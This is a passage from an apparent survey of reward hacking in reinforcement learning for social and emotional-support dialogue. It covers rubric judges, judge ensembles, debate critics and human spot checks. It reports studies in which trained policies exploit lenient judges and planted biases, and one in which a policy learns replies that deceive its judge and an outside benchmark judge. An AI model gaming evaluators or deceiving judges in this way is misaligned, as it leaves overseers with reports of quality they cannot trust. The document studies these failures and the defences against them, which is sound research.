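Here A_reply is the GRPO advantage of the whole reply, p and q are the token's probabilities before and after the policy reads the feedback, and η sets the weight of the correction. Suppose the policy tells the friend who was hurt about the missed wedding that she is overreacting, and she responds coldly. If the feedback lowers the probability of "overreacting" from 0.20 to 0.05, the logarithm of q/p is about −1.39, so training makes that word less likely. If the feedback doesn't change a word's probability, that word gets no correction.

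Ye and colleagues tested the value of reactions by training another version that used rubric scores instead. The table compares the two versions with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy. EmoHarbor tests emotional support, and GPT-4o both plays the person in distress and gives the ratings.

| Measure | Reactions | Rubric instead |
|---|---|---|
| EmoHarbor overall, 1 to 5 | 2.27 | 2.18 |
| EmoHarbor mood improvement, 1 to 5 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
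| EmoHarbor problem resolution, 1 to 5 | 1.86 | 1.90 |
| SOTOPIA goal completion, 0 to 10 | 8.41 | 8.17 |
| SOTOPIA-hard goal completion, 0 to 10 | 7.19 | 7.23 |

The table shows mixed results and small differences, although Ye and colleagues say that the full method consistently did better. The version without reactions scored slightly higher on mood improvement, where reactions should matter most.

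Human raters leaned towards the version trained on reactions. In 50 SOTOPIA dialogues, they preferred it in 22 comparisons (44 per cent) and the rubric version in 16 (32 per cent), with the rest tied. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. In emotional support, they preferred the version trained on reactions in 46 per cent of comparisons.

The reactions in this study came from two language models, one fine-tuned to play people in distress and the other Qwen3-8B. Ye and colleagues argue that comparing several reactions at once reduces the effect of noise, but it can't correct a bias that all the reactions share. If the user model thanks the policy for every reply, the reactions don't show which reply was better, and the judge has to rank the replies by its own preferences. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test other user models, and the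 user model was the choice that mattered most in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The emotional support results are somewhat reassuring, because GPT-4o played the user in EmoHarbor but not in training.

### What a change of partner can detect

A developer can separate the partner's contribution from the judge's by changing one at a time. The numbers in the table are invented. Each is the trained buyer's gain in goal completion over the untrained buyer under the same conditions.

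| | Training judge | Held-out judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training partner | +2.0 | +1.8 |
| New partner | +0.5 | +0.4 |

Replacing the judge removes 0.2 points of the gain, while replacing the partner removes 1.5. Most of this buyer's improvement therefore depends on the seller it trained with, and a better judge would hardly help. SOTOPIA-RL's gains also varied more across partners than across judges. With a method like RLVER, replacing the user model changes both the partner and the judge, so the developer would also need another model to score the finished conversations.

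A gain may disappear with a new partner even if the policy didn't exploit the old one. The new seller may be so firm that no buyer could do much better, or so generous that the untrained buyer already gets a good price. Comparing the gain across several partners of differing firmness would help distinguish these cases.

Changing the partner also can't reveal a weakness that all the partners share. Developers train most chat models to be helpful and agreeable, so simulated sellers built on models from five different companies might all yield to a buyer who complains long enough. The buyer's gain would then carry over to all five simulated sellers but not to human ones.

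A simple test before training can expose some of this weakness. The developer could script a buyer who repeats "$70" every turn without giving a reason, then record how far each seller comes down. A seller that drops to $75 rewards persistence alone. In emotional support, the script could send the same stock sympathy to every simulated user and record how much the emotion score rises. Neither test measures how readily real people give way, which would require a human comparison, such as having people play the seller against the same script.

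## Do detailed rubrics prevent gaming?

A rubric replaces one broad question, such as whether a reply was supportive, with a list of narrower ones. A developer can weight the items, require the judge to quote the words that satisfy each one, and check the quotations afterwards. *SOTOPIA-RL*'s separate scores for goal, relationship and knowledge work like a short rubric. Many newer methods use longer lists. The judge marks each item as met or not met, and the reward is

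R = (weight of the items met) / (total weight)

Narrow questions should leave less room for a judge's general impression to raise the score. But a policy can still earn undeserved reward if the judge credits items the reply didn't meet, or if the reply meets the items but is worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention.

### Full marks for the worse reply

Suppose someone writes that her flatmate moved out yesterday while she was at work, that she came home to an empty room, and that she feels stupid for not seeing it coming. Reply A is: "You came home and her room was just empty? Anyone would be reeling. What had things been like between you?" Reply B is: "You feel stupid, and that's understandable, since she must have been planning this for weeks. How do you feel when you look at her empty room? You could advertise it tonight, so you don't get stuck with the whole rent."

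| Item | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a feeling she stated | 3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions a detail of what happened | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that her reaction is understandable | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks an open question | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a practical step | 1 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 6 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |

The judge's answers are all correct, and it could support every "yes" with a quotation. But reply B half agrees that she was stupid, prompts her to dwell on the empty room and adds the rent to her worries. Most people would probably rather receive reply A. If these were the only two replies in a GRPO group, A would get an advantage of −1 and B +1, so training would favour replies like B.

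A careless judge could make a different error. She never said she was reeling, but the judge might accept "reeling" as close enough to the first item and raise reply A's score to 9.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues call this second error "verifier failure", where the verifier is the judge that checks the rubric items. They treat a reply that meets the items but is worse overall as a limitation of the rubric. Their experiments measured both problems.

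### Credit for unmet items

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained one policy on scores from GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, and another on scores from GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, from three model families, then graded the answers with the same rubrics. The panel's scores did not affect the reward.

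Before training, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched the panel majority's on 83 per cent of items in medicine and 76 per cent in science, while GPT-OSS-120B's matched on 92 per cent in both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the items that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Field | Share of new credits that the panel rejected |
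|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

The rejected share under GPT-4o-mini could have risen even if the number of wrong credits didn't, because a policy earns fewer genuine new credits once it has made the easy improvements. The panel's scores are clearer evidence that the policy got better at exploiting the judge. In medicine, they rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising.

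Scores also declined on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then ended at 0.277. The paper reports that the policy lost a quarter of its gain, but these scores imply about a fifth. The policy trained with the stronger judge ended at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to help sort 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit into three causes. In 36 per cent of cases, the answer met only part of a multi-part requirement. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out, and in 29 per cent it accepted something merely related, such as "reeling" for "stupid". GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three causes were nearly the same for both. A developer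 could try to prevent credit for partly met requirements by splitting them into separate items, though the study didn't test this.

Other language-model judges also tend to be more lenient than people. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark with human labels, language models gave positive verdicts on 55.6 to 62.9 per cent of items, compared with 47.1 per cent for people.

### When to stop training

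A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They sampled ten answers to each question with the rubric in the policy's instructions, then compared the probability that the policy assigned to each answer with and without the rubric. A shrinking difference means that the policy's ordinary answers are becoming more like those it writes when given the rubric.

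Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. The weak training judge's score peaked at or near the end of training, so it didn't show when the panel's scores had peaked. But a policy could learn a bad rubric as thoroughly as a good one, so the measure doesn't protect against omissions in the rubric.

### A better judge with the same rubric

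To test the rubrics themselves, the researchers compared medical answers from the original model with those from the policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B's scores. With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without it, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

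| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The most likely cause is what the rubrics rewarded. Items that required an answer to contain something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while items about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the policy's score on the required-content items rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, and its score on the avoidance items fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Its answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present this link as a correlation because they didn't train a policy on a more balanced rubric.

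A stronger judge therefore removes most verifier failure but not the rubric's limitations. Overall ratings still fell after training with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, but by less than with GPT-4o-mini. In medicine, they fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26, and in science by 0.31 instead of 1.65.

The evidence for the rubric's limitations is weaker than the evidence for verifier failure. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel's verdicts on single items with those of medical and science experts, and found that the panel agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. They report no such check on the overall ratings. The judges without the rubric were also told to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. These criteria are reasonable, but they may have made the original model's lead larger than it would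 be with readers who value completeness.

### Biases planted in the judge

In both of these failures, the researchers had to infer from other judges when the reward had gone wrong. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by deliberately building a fault into the reward. In its training environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer shows a habit the researchers chose. They can then track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

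They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, with one planted bias per run. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus had created a clear gap between the two scores and the habit had become common in high-scoring answers. Because that date depends on the thresholds for "clear" and "common", they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

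| Habit that earned the bonus | Start in instruction following | Start in health |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | No hacking | Step 68 |
| A set format | Step 301 | No hacking |
| Praising its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The researchers attribute the timing to how often each habit accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. In instruction following, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, while the odds of using the rewarded words were slightly higher. The policy exploited the rewarded words first and self-praise last. The health runs followed the same pattern, but three runs per task are little evidence for a general rule.

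Exploits that appeared late still did harm. On HealthBench, the self-praising policy scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 for a policy trained without a planted bias.

In a real training run, a developer has no separate clean score, so the researchers built a detection agent that sees only the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. It compares early answers with late ones, looks for a pattern that has become more common, and narrows down when the change began. The better version's estimate was off from the reference step by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, failed to detect hacking in any of the three health runs, even though one of them could see the scores. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

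Neither study tested social dialogue. The findings on verifier failure and rubric limitations come from medicine and science, and the findings on planted biases come from instruction following and health. The rubric problem could well be worse in negotiation or emotional support, because much there depends on what a speaker avoids, such as pressure, false promises and empty agreement. This is an inference, and nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on such conversations.

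### Kardia-R1's rubric for empathy

*Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) used a rubric as a reward for emotional support. GPT-4o played both sides of the training conversations, using profiles from an online personality forum. The policy first learned to imitate the easier conversations and then trained with GRPO on the harder ones. Qwen3-8B scored each reply for relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with the persona, and safety. These scores made up a third of the reward. The rest came from following the required format and naming the user's emotion correctly, which a simple rule could check.

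GPT-5-mini then evaluated the policies on the same five qualities. The table shows its ratings for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Quality | Original model | Imitation only | Imitation, then rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.22 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Fluency | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.95 |
| Empathy | 2.59 | 3.74 | 3.79 |
| Persona consistency | 3.75 | 4.39 | 4.64 |
| Safety | 4.49 | 4.54 | 4.66 |

Imitation produced almost all of the gain in empathy, although Yuan and colleagues call the rubric reward crucial. The reward most clearly improved persona consistency. With Gemma-2B as the policy, the reward slightly lowered relevance and safety.

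Three psychology experts also compared replies in 160 test cases and generally preferred Kardia-R1 to GPT-4o and to PsyLLM, a specialised support model. When the experts couldn't settle a disagreement, a language model decided. The experts didn't compare Kardia-R1 with the version trained by imitation alone, so their preferences don't show whether the rubric helped.

Changing the judge from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5-mini can expose some verifier failures, but it can't reveal that the rubric is missing a quality, because both judges scored the same five qualities. Other benchmarks are a better test. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran Kardia-R1 on three of them. Each cell gives the original Qwen2.5-7B's score, then Kardia-R1's.

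| Judge | SentientBench | EQBench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1, then 25.5 | 42.5, then 28.8 | 15.4, then 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6, then 26.7 | 43.4, then 24.0 | 16.0, then 12.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9, then 63.5 | 32.1, then 24.2 | 23.0, then 11.8 |

Kardia-R1 improved on supportive conversation with a simulated user but got worse on the other two benchmarks, regardless of which model was the judge. The researchers who ran these tests were comparing Kardia-R1 with their own competing method, and the declines may come from Kardia-R1's imitation stage or its unusual output format. Still, the results give little reason to think that five broad rubric items captured empathy in general.

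### Binary or graded items

A judge can use a rubric item to mark whether a reply did something or to rate how well it did it. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which graded long research reports, found that judges' agreement with people was about 20 points higher on two-level items than on three-level ones, measured by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies each possible verdict. If the verdicts were equally common, random guessing would score about 50 out of 100 with two levels and 33 with three, so much of the difference could come from having fewer options.

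Other evidence favours graded scales. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three numerical scales and found that judges agreed most with people on the 0-to-5 scale. In *PersistBench* (2026), a five-point scale gave the most consistent scores for sycophancy, but consistency here meant agreement among three language models, not agreement with people.

None of these comparisons trained a policy, and training one might change the answer. Once a reply satisfies a binary item, a second sentence of sympathy doesn't raise the score, whereas a graded empathy item could keep rewarding more effusive replies. But a binary item gives a clumsy acknowledgement the same score as a perceptive one, as the two replies about the flatmate showed.

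One way to avoid this is to compare each reply with a fixed reference answer. For empathetic dialogue, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, gave a reward of 1 only when a reply was better than a reference answer of middling quality. They also trained a separate model to reward replies that sounded human. When trained without the conversation, that model favoured human-sounding replies that didn't fit what the user had said. Detailed criteria would not have fixed this, because the model lacked the context needed to apply them.

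### Penalties for manipulation

A rubric can also penalise faults. In the scoring rule used by Mahmoud and colleagues, a reply earns a negative item's weight by avoiding the fault. Suppose the flatmate rubric had a negative item, with a weight of 4, for confirming the person's harsh view of herself. Reply A would earn those 4 points and reply B would not, so both would score 10 out of 14. Reply A would come out ahead only if the weight were above 4. A rubric can therefore include a penalty that is too small to change which reply training favours.

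Penalties also cover only the faults that someone has thought of. A developer could add items for threats, invented facts and false urgency, and the policy might learn to make people feel guilty instead. Some systems add penalties as problems appear. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a research agent called DR Tulu gets new negative rules whenever training reveals an exploit. When *AMARIS* (2026) detects hacking, it rewrites the item responsible, adds a penalty, and strengthens the penalty if the exploit has occurred before. Neither example shows that penalties would stop a negotiator or a companion from manipulating people. Testing that would require training one policy with the penalties and one without, then having people check both for manipulation.

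### One call or several

Scoring all rubric items in one call may produce a halo effect, so *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses a separate call for each item. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a direct test for the problem, which is whether a verdict changes when the other items in the call change.

Judging each rubric item in a separate call isn't clearly more accurate than judging them all together. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges that read images as well as text, GPT-4o did worse when it scored everything at once. But across twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), separate calls lowered macro-F1 by 3.0 points when the judges had to give reasons and by 0.2 when they didn't. Asking for reasons improved accuracy in joint calls and reduced it in separate ones. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues found that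 grading items one at a time changed agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points.

These effects are much smaller than the difference between a weak judge and a strong one. They were also measured on answers that no policy had optimised. Separate calls might still limit how much a policy can raise its score for reaching a goal by being warm, but the experiments didn't test that.

### Rubrics that change

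A fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of items at each training step so that the policy can't rely on the same list every time, but this can't add items the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty items before training, while *CARE* (2026) updates the rubric during training to close loopholes and cover new kinds of hacking. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, policies soon replaced a blocked exploit with another, which suggests that such updates would have to be frequent.

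A developer can also limit what the judge has to decide and what it sees. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses code to check items where it can, and shows the judge only the evidence each item requires. In the chair sale, code could check the price, and the judge could decide whether the seller had agreed by reading only the last two turns, without the earlier flattery.

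The most relevant evidence for social dialogue comes from Huang, Han and colleagues, whose rubric changes from turn to turn. A generator reads the conversation and sets specific criteria and weights for understanding the person, acknowledging their feelings and helping them move forward. For the woman whose flatmate left, it might give most weight to her feelings at first and to practical help once she asks what to do about the rent. The generator learned partly from 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared.

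The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with this rubric in place of RLVER's reward. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the model's score rose from 32.0 to 37.7 on EQBench3 and from 19.2 to 38.4 on EMPA. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, its EMPA score rose from 26.1 to 95.8. A DeepSeek model had also scored the replies during training, but family preference can't explain the whole difference between the two judges, because the gain was almost as large with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

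This is good evidence that a rubric adapted to the conversation can work better than RLVER's reward, at least as judged by three language models. It is weaker evidence that such a rubric prevents gaming, because the rubric generator stayed frozen while the policy trained. The generator could adapt the rubric to what the user said but could not learn from a new exploit.

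## Do more judges, stronger judges or human checks prevent gaming?

Even with a better rubric, one language model still decides whether a reply meets it. A developer can also average several judges, use a stronger judge, train a second model to criticise each reply, or ask people to rate a sample of the conversations. Averaging is the easiest to add, and simple arithmetic shows how much it can help.

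### What averaging removes

Suppose m judges score the same reply. Each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The error in their average score then has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

If each judge's error has variance σ², averaging the scores of five judges with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance to 0.2σ². If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging five scores reduces it only to 0.68σ², and no number of judges can bring it below 0.6σ².

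In the earlier example of choosing the best of 16 replies, true quality and a single judge's error both had a standard deviation of 1.

| Judges | Error variance | Score of the chosen reply | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Five, error correlation 0.6 | 0.68 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| Five, unrelated errors | 0.2 | 1.94 | 1.62 |
| A perfect judge | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

The five correlated judges give less than a quarter of the improvement a perfect judge would give, while five judges with unrelated errors give about 70 per cent.

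Averaging the scores of several judges doesn't reduce a bias they all share. If each judge gives two undeserved points for praising the seller, the average score is also two points too high. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that a shared error doesn't affect the ranking of replies to a prompt if it raises all their scores equally. A bonus for flattery can change the ranking because it raises some replies' scores more than others.

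Disagreement between judges can't reveal such an error either. Suppose all five give the flattering offer a 9. Their scores would be the same whether it deserves a 9 or it deserves a 7 and every judge overrates it by two points. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. Finding it takes outside evidence, such as human ratings or an agreed price.

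### How independent are language-model judges?

By the same formula, a panel of m judges with correlation ρ is as informative as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 are as informative as about 1.5 independent ones.

Several studies have measured the correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges pick the better of two answers in RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for products sold online.

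| Panel | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. The panel barely beat its best member on one dataset (72.0 against 71.8 per cent) and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. This comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because Kohli used the human labels to identify the best one, and a developer without labels wouldn't know which to choose.

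The three frontier models in the table were correct about 92 per cent of the time, far more often than the small ones, but they shared more of their errors. They came from three different companies, so using judges from different providers doesn't guarantee independence. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, their correlation was 0.60.

Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier judges doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8. But on RewardBench the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three frontier models alone. Adding judges whose errors are more independent is of limited use if those judges are wrong much more often.

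None of these panels judged social dialogue, where the correlation could well be higher because most chat models share a polite, thorough style and may score it highly in other models' responses. In the mediation study described earlier, three language models agreed with one another about consensus much more than they agreed with legal experts.

### Mean, minimum or a penalty for disagreement

Averaging isn't the only way to combine scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean with two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score, which protects the policy from an exploit as long as at least one judge isn't fooled. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

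R = mean − λ × variance

Here are three possible replies at one point in the chair sale, with invented scores from five judges. I set λ to 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues.

| Buyer's reply | Judges' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers $80, citing the scratch | 7, 7, 8, 7, 6 | 7.0 | 6 | 6.8 |
| Offers $92 and declares that both sides have got what they wanted | 10, 10, 6, 5, 5 | 7.2 | 5 | 4.5 |
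| Offers $80, citing the scratch, with three sentences of praise | 9, 9, 10, 9, 8 | 9.0 | 8 | 8.8 |

Two judges overrate the second reply because it declares success, so the mean ranks it above the first. The two cautious rules correctly rank the first above the second. But all three rules rank the flattering reply highest, because every judge overrates it.

The cautious rules also have drawbacks. If one judge is stricter than the rest, the minimum is that judge's score, so the developer has to put the judges on a common scale first. Penalising disagreement is risky when people would disagree too. A dry joke between old friends may be appropriate, but some judges will rate it as cold. A policy trained with the penalty might learn to avoid such remarks and write only what every judge scores the same way.

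### Reward-model ensembles in 2023 and since

Coste and colleagues trained an ensemble of five small reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and used a much larger reward model in place of human raters. When they chose the best of up to 12,500 replies, they prevented over-optimisation entirely by using either the lowest of the five scores or the mean score minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. The mean alone did not prevent it when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

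Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more sceptical conclusion with reward models trained on human comparisons. Their ensembles usually beat single models, especially when each member had been pretrained separately, and averaging the members' scores worked about as well as more cautious ways of combining them. But the policies still found exploits that every member scored highly. About 8 per cent of the chatbot answers in the training comparisons used a list format. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble's score, about half of the policy's answers did, and summaries doubled in length.

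Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training leads the policy to produce outputs unlike any in the comparisons used to train the reward models, and that the reward models can all misjudge these outputs in the same way. Their scores then agree, so neither penalizing disagreement nor using the lowest score protects against the error.

Afrin and Shihab's recent experiment fits this account. They used up to five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each school mathematics question. Using five models instead of one substantially reduced how much the scores overstated answer quality, and slightly improved the chosen answers. No rule for combining the scores clearly beat taking their mean. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10 per cent of the questions, although about 37 per cent had a correct answer among the 32. The experiment used only 120 questions and a very weak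 model to answer them, so it could have missed small differences between the rules.

### A stronger judge that reasons first

A better judge might not have a weakness that several other judges share. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring provides a safer reward. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, as the gold-standard judge. They had it score a large set of answers from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores.

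Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, while others learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies on each judge's scores for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold-standard judge score their replies to 1,000 new prompts. In the table, an agreement of 100 would mean a judge always matched the gold standard.

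| Training judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Result by the gold standard's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold standard's examples | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold standard | 89.3 | High scores |

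Every judge that didn't reason was easy to hack. The policies reached almost the maximum score from the training judge while their gold-standard scores fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the largest didn't prevent it. Neither did adding rubrics or a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

Again, a judge's agreement with the gold standard before training poorly predicted how policies trained with that judge would turn out. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the gold standard more than any other judge in the table, but the policies trained with it hacked the reward. The 4B reasoning judge agreed less, yet the policies trained with it scored highly.

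Those high scores were misleading too. The gold-standard scores of policies trained on reasoning judges rose slowly for most of the run, then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers read over 100 replies from one of these policies, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write replies that deceived the judge into rating them highly. The researchers rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to warn against the tactic, but the judge still did not detect it.

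The deception also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, this 8-billion-parameter policy beat the reference model on about 90 per cent of creative-writing prompts, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. It won on only 39 per cent of the benchmark's other prompts, but a second policy, trained on a judge that compared pairs, reached 86 per cent there by similar means.

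Policies that started from the two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark. The judges are also no longer among the strongest available, and a newer one might not be misled by these particular replies. Still, the study shows that a small policy can learn to mislead judges far more capable than itself, including one it never trained against.

### What a held-out judge can show

A developer who looked only at scores would have concluded that the reasoning judges worked. The training judge, the gold-standard judge and the benchmark's judge all rated the policy highly, even though the training judge was a much smaller model from a different company and the benchmark's judge compared answers in pairs. Agreement among held-out judges therefore does not rule out gaming. SOTOPIA-RL's policy improved with all five of its judges, but this calls for the same caution because the judges are correlated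 and provide much less evidence than five independent ones would.

Disagreement between judges can be a useful warning, though agreement is little evidence that nothing is wrong. When the training judge's score keeps rising while a held-out judge's score falls, something has probably gone wrong, as it had with all the judges that didn't reason. The panel of models from three companies also caught many false credits in the rubric experiments described earlier.

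Even a warning can be unreliable when quality is a matter of opinion. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found that their rankings correlated at 0.42 on mathematics questions but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A policy could therefore look better or worse depending on which judge the developer picked.

A held-out judge also loses its value if the developer keeps using it to make decisions. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten versions of a policy favours the version that benefits most from the judge's errors. The final check needs a judge, or preferably a group of people, that had no role in choosing the policy.

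### A trained critic

Another approach is to give the judge the case against each reply during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model called Alice solved a mathematics problem, and a second player, Bob, criticised the solution. A weaker judge read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and Bob's was the remainder. If six votes went to Alice, Alice got 0.75 and Bob got 0.25.

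One model played both Alice and Bob and learned from both roles. In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only Alice's first answer matters once training ends. Bob is there to keep weak answers from earning reward during training, and he may argue as forcefully as possible even against a correct solution.

The researchers compared debate with training on the same judge without a critic, and with rewards from the known answers.

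| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45 per cent of the difference between training on the judge alone and training on the known answers. More importantly, it kept accuracy near its peak. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after the peak while the reward kept rising, and eventually almost all of Alice's answers contained text meant to sway the verdict. This difference matters most where there are no known answers, because a developer then can't tell when to stop training.

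Bob gamed the judge as well. In early experiments with no length limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented the collapse, but Bob still quibbled over wording and emphatically claimed to have found fatal flaws. A short limit may also stop him from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the critic to game the judge unless the developer restricts it.

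In the same study, critics that didn't train alongside Alice brought no improvement over the judge alone, so adding an existing model as a critic may not be enough. When the researchers weakened the judge, letting Alice answer Bob's criticism restored much of the lost accuracy. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge and reward hacking got worse. They attribute the different result partly to the easier problems in the Wells study.

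Nobody appears to have tested this kind of training on social dialogue. It might help most when a critic can point to clear evidence. For example, if the buyer announces a deal at $80, the critic can show that the seller never agreed. It is harder to settle whether a hurt friend has really forgiven someone, and the more persuasive side may win regardless of the truth. A critic could also find fault with any attempt at consolation, by calling a brief reply cold and a long one smothering. The policy might then learn to write whatever is hardest to criticise, which may not comfort anyone.

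### Rating a random sample during training

People can't rate every reply, but they can rate enough to show whether the judge's scores still match human ratings as well as they did at the start of training. At regular intervals, the developer has the current policy hold a set of test conversations and picks some at random for people to rate. The difference between the judge's scores and the human ratings on those conversations shows how much the judge overrates the policy at that point.

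The sample has to be random. If people rated only the conversations the judge scored highest, the gap would look too large, because the highest scores are partly due to luck. The sample also has to come from the current policy, since a gap measured before training can't reveal errors the policy has since learned to exploit. Raters should see conversations from different stages mixed together, without knowing which stage each came from.

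The same ratings can correct the judge's mean. This method, prediction-powered inference, accepts that the judge is biased and uses the human sample to estimate and remove the bias. In the form given by *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026),

corrected mean = judge's mean − average judge-human gap in the rated sample

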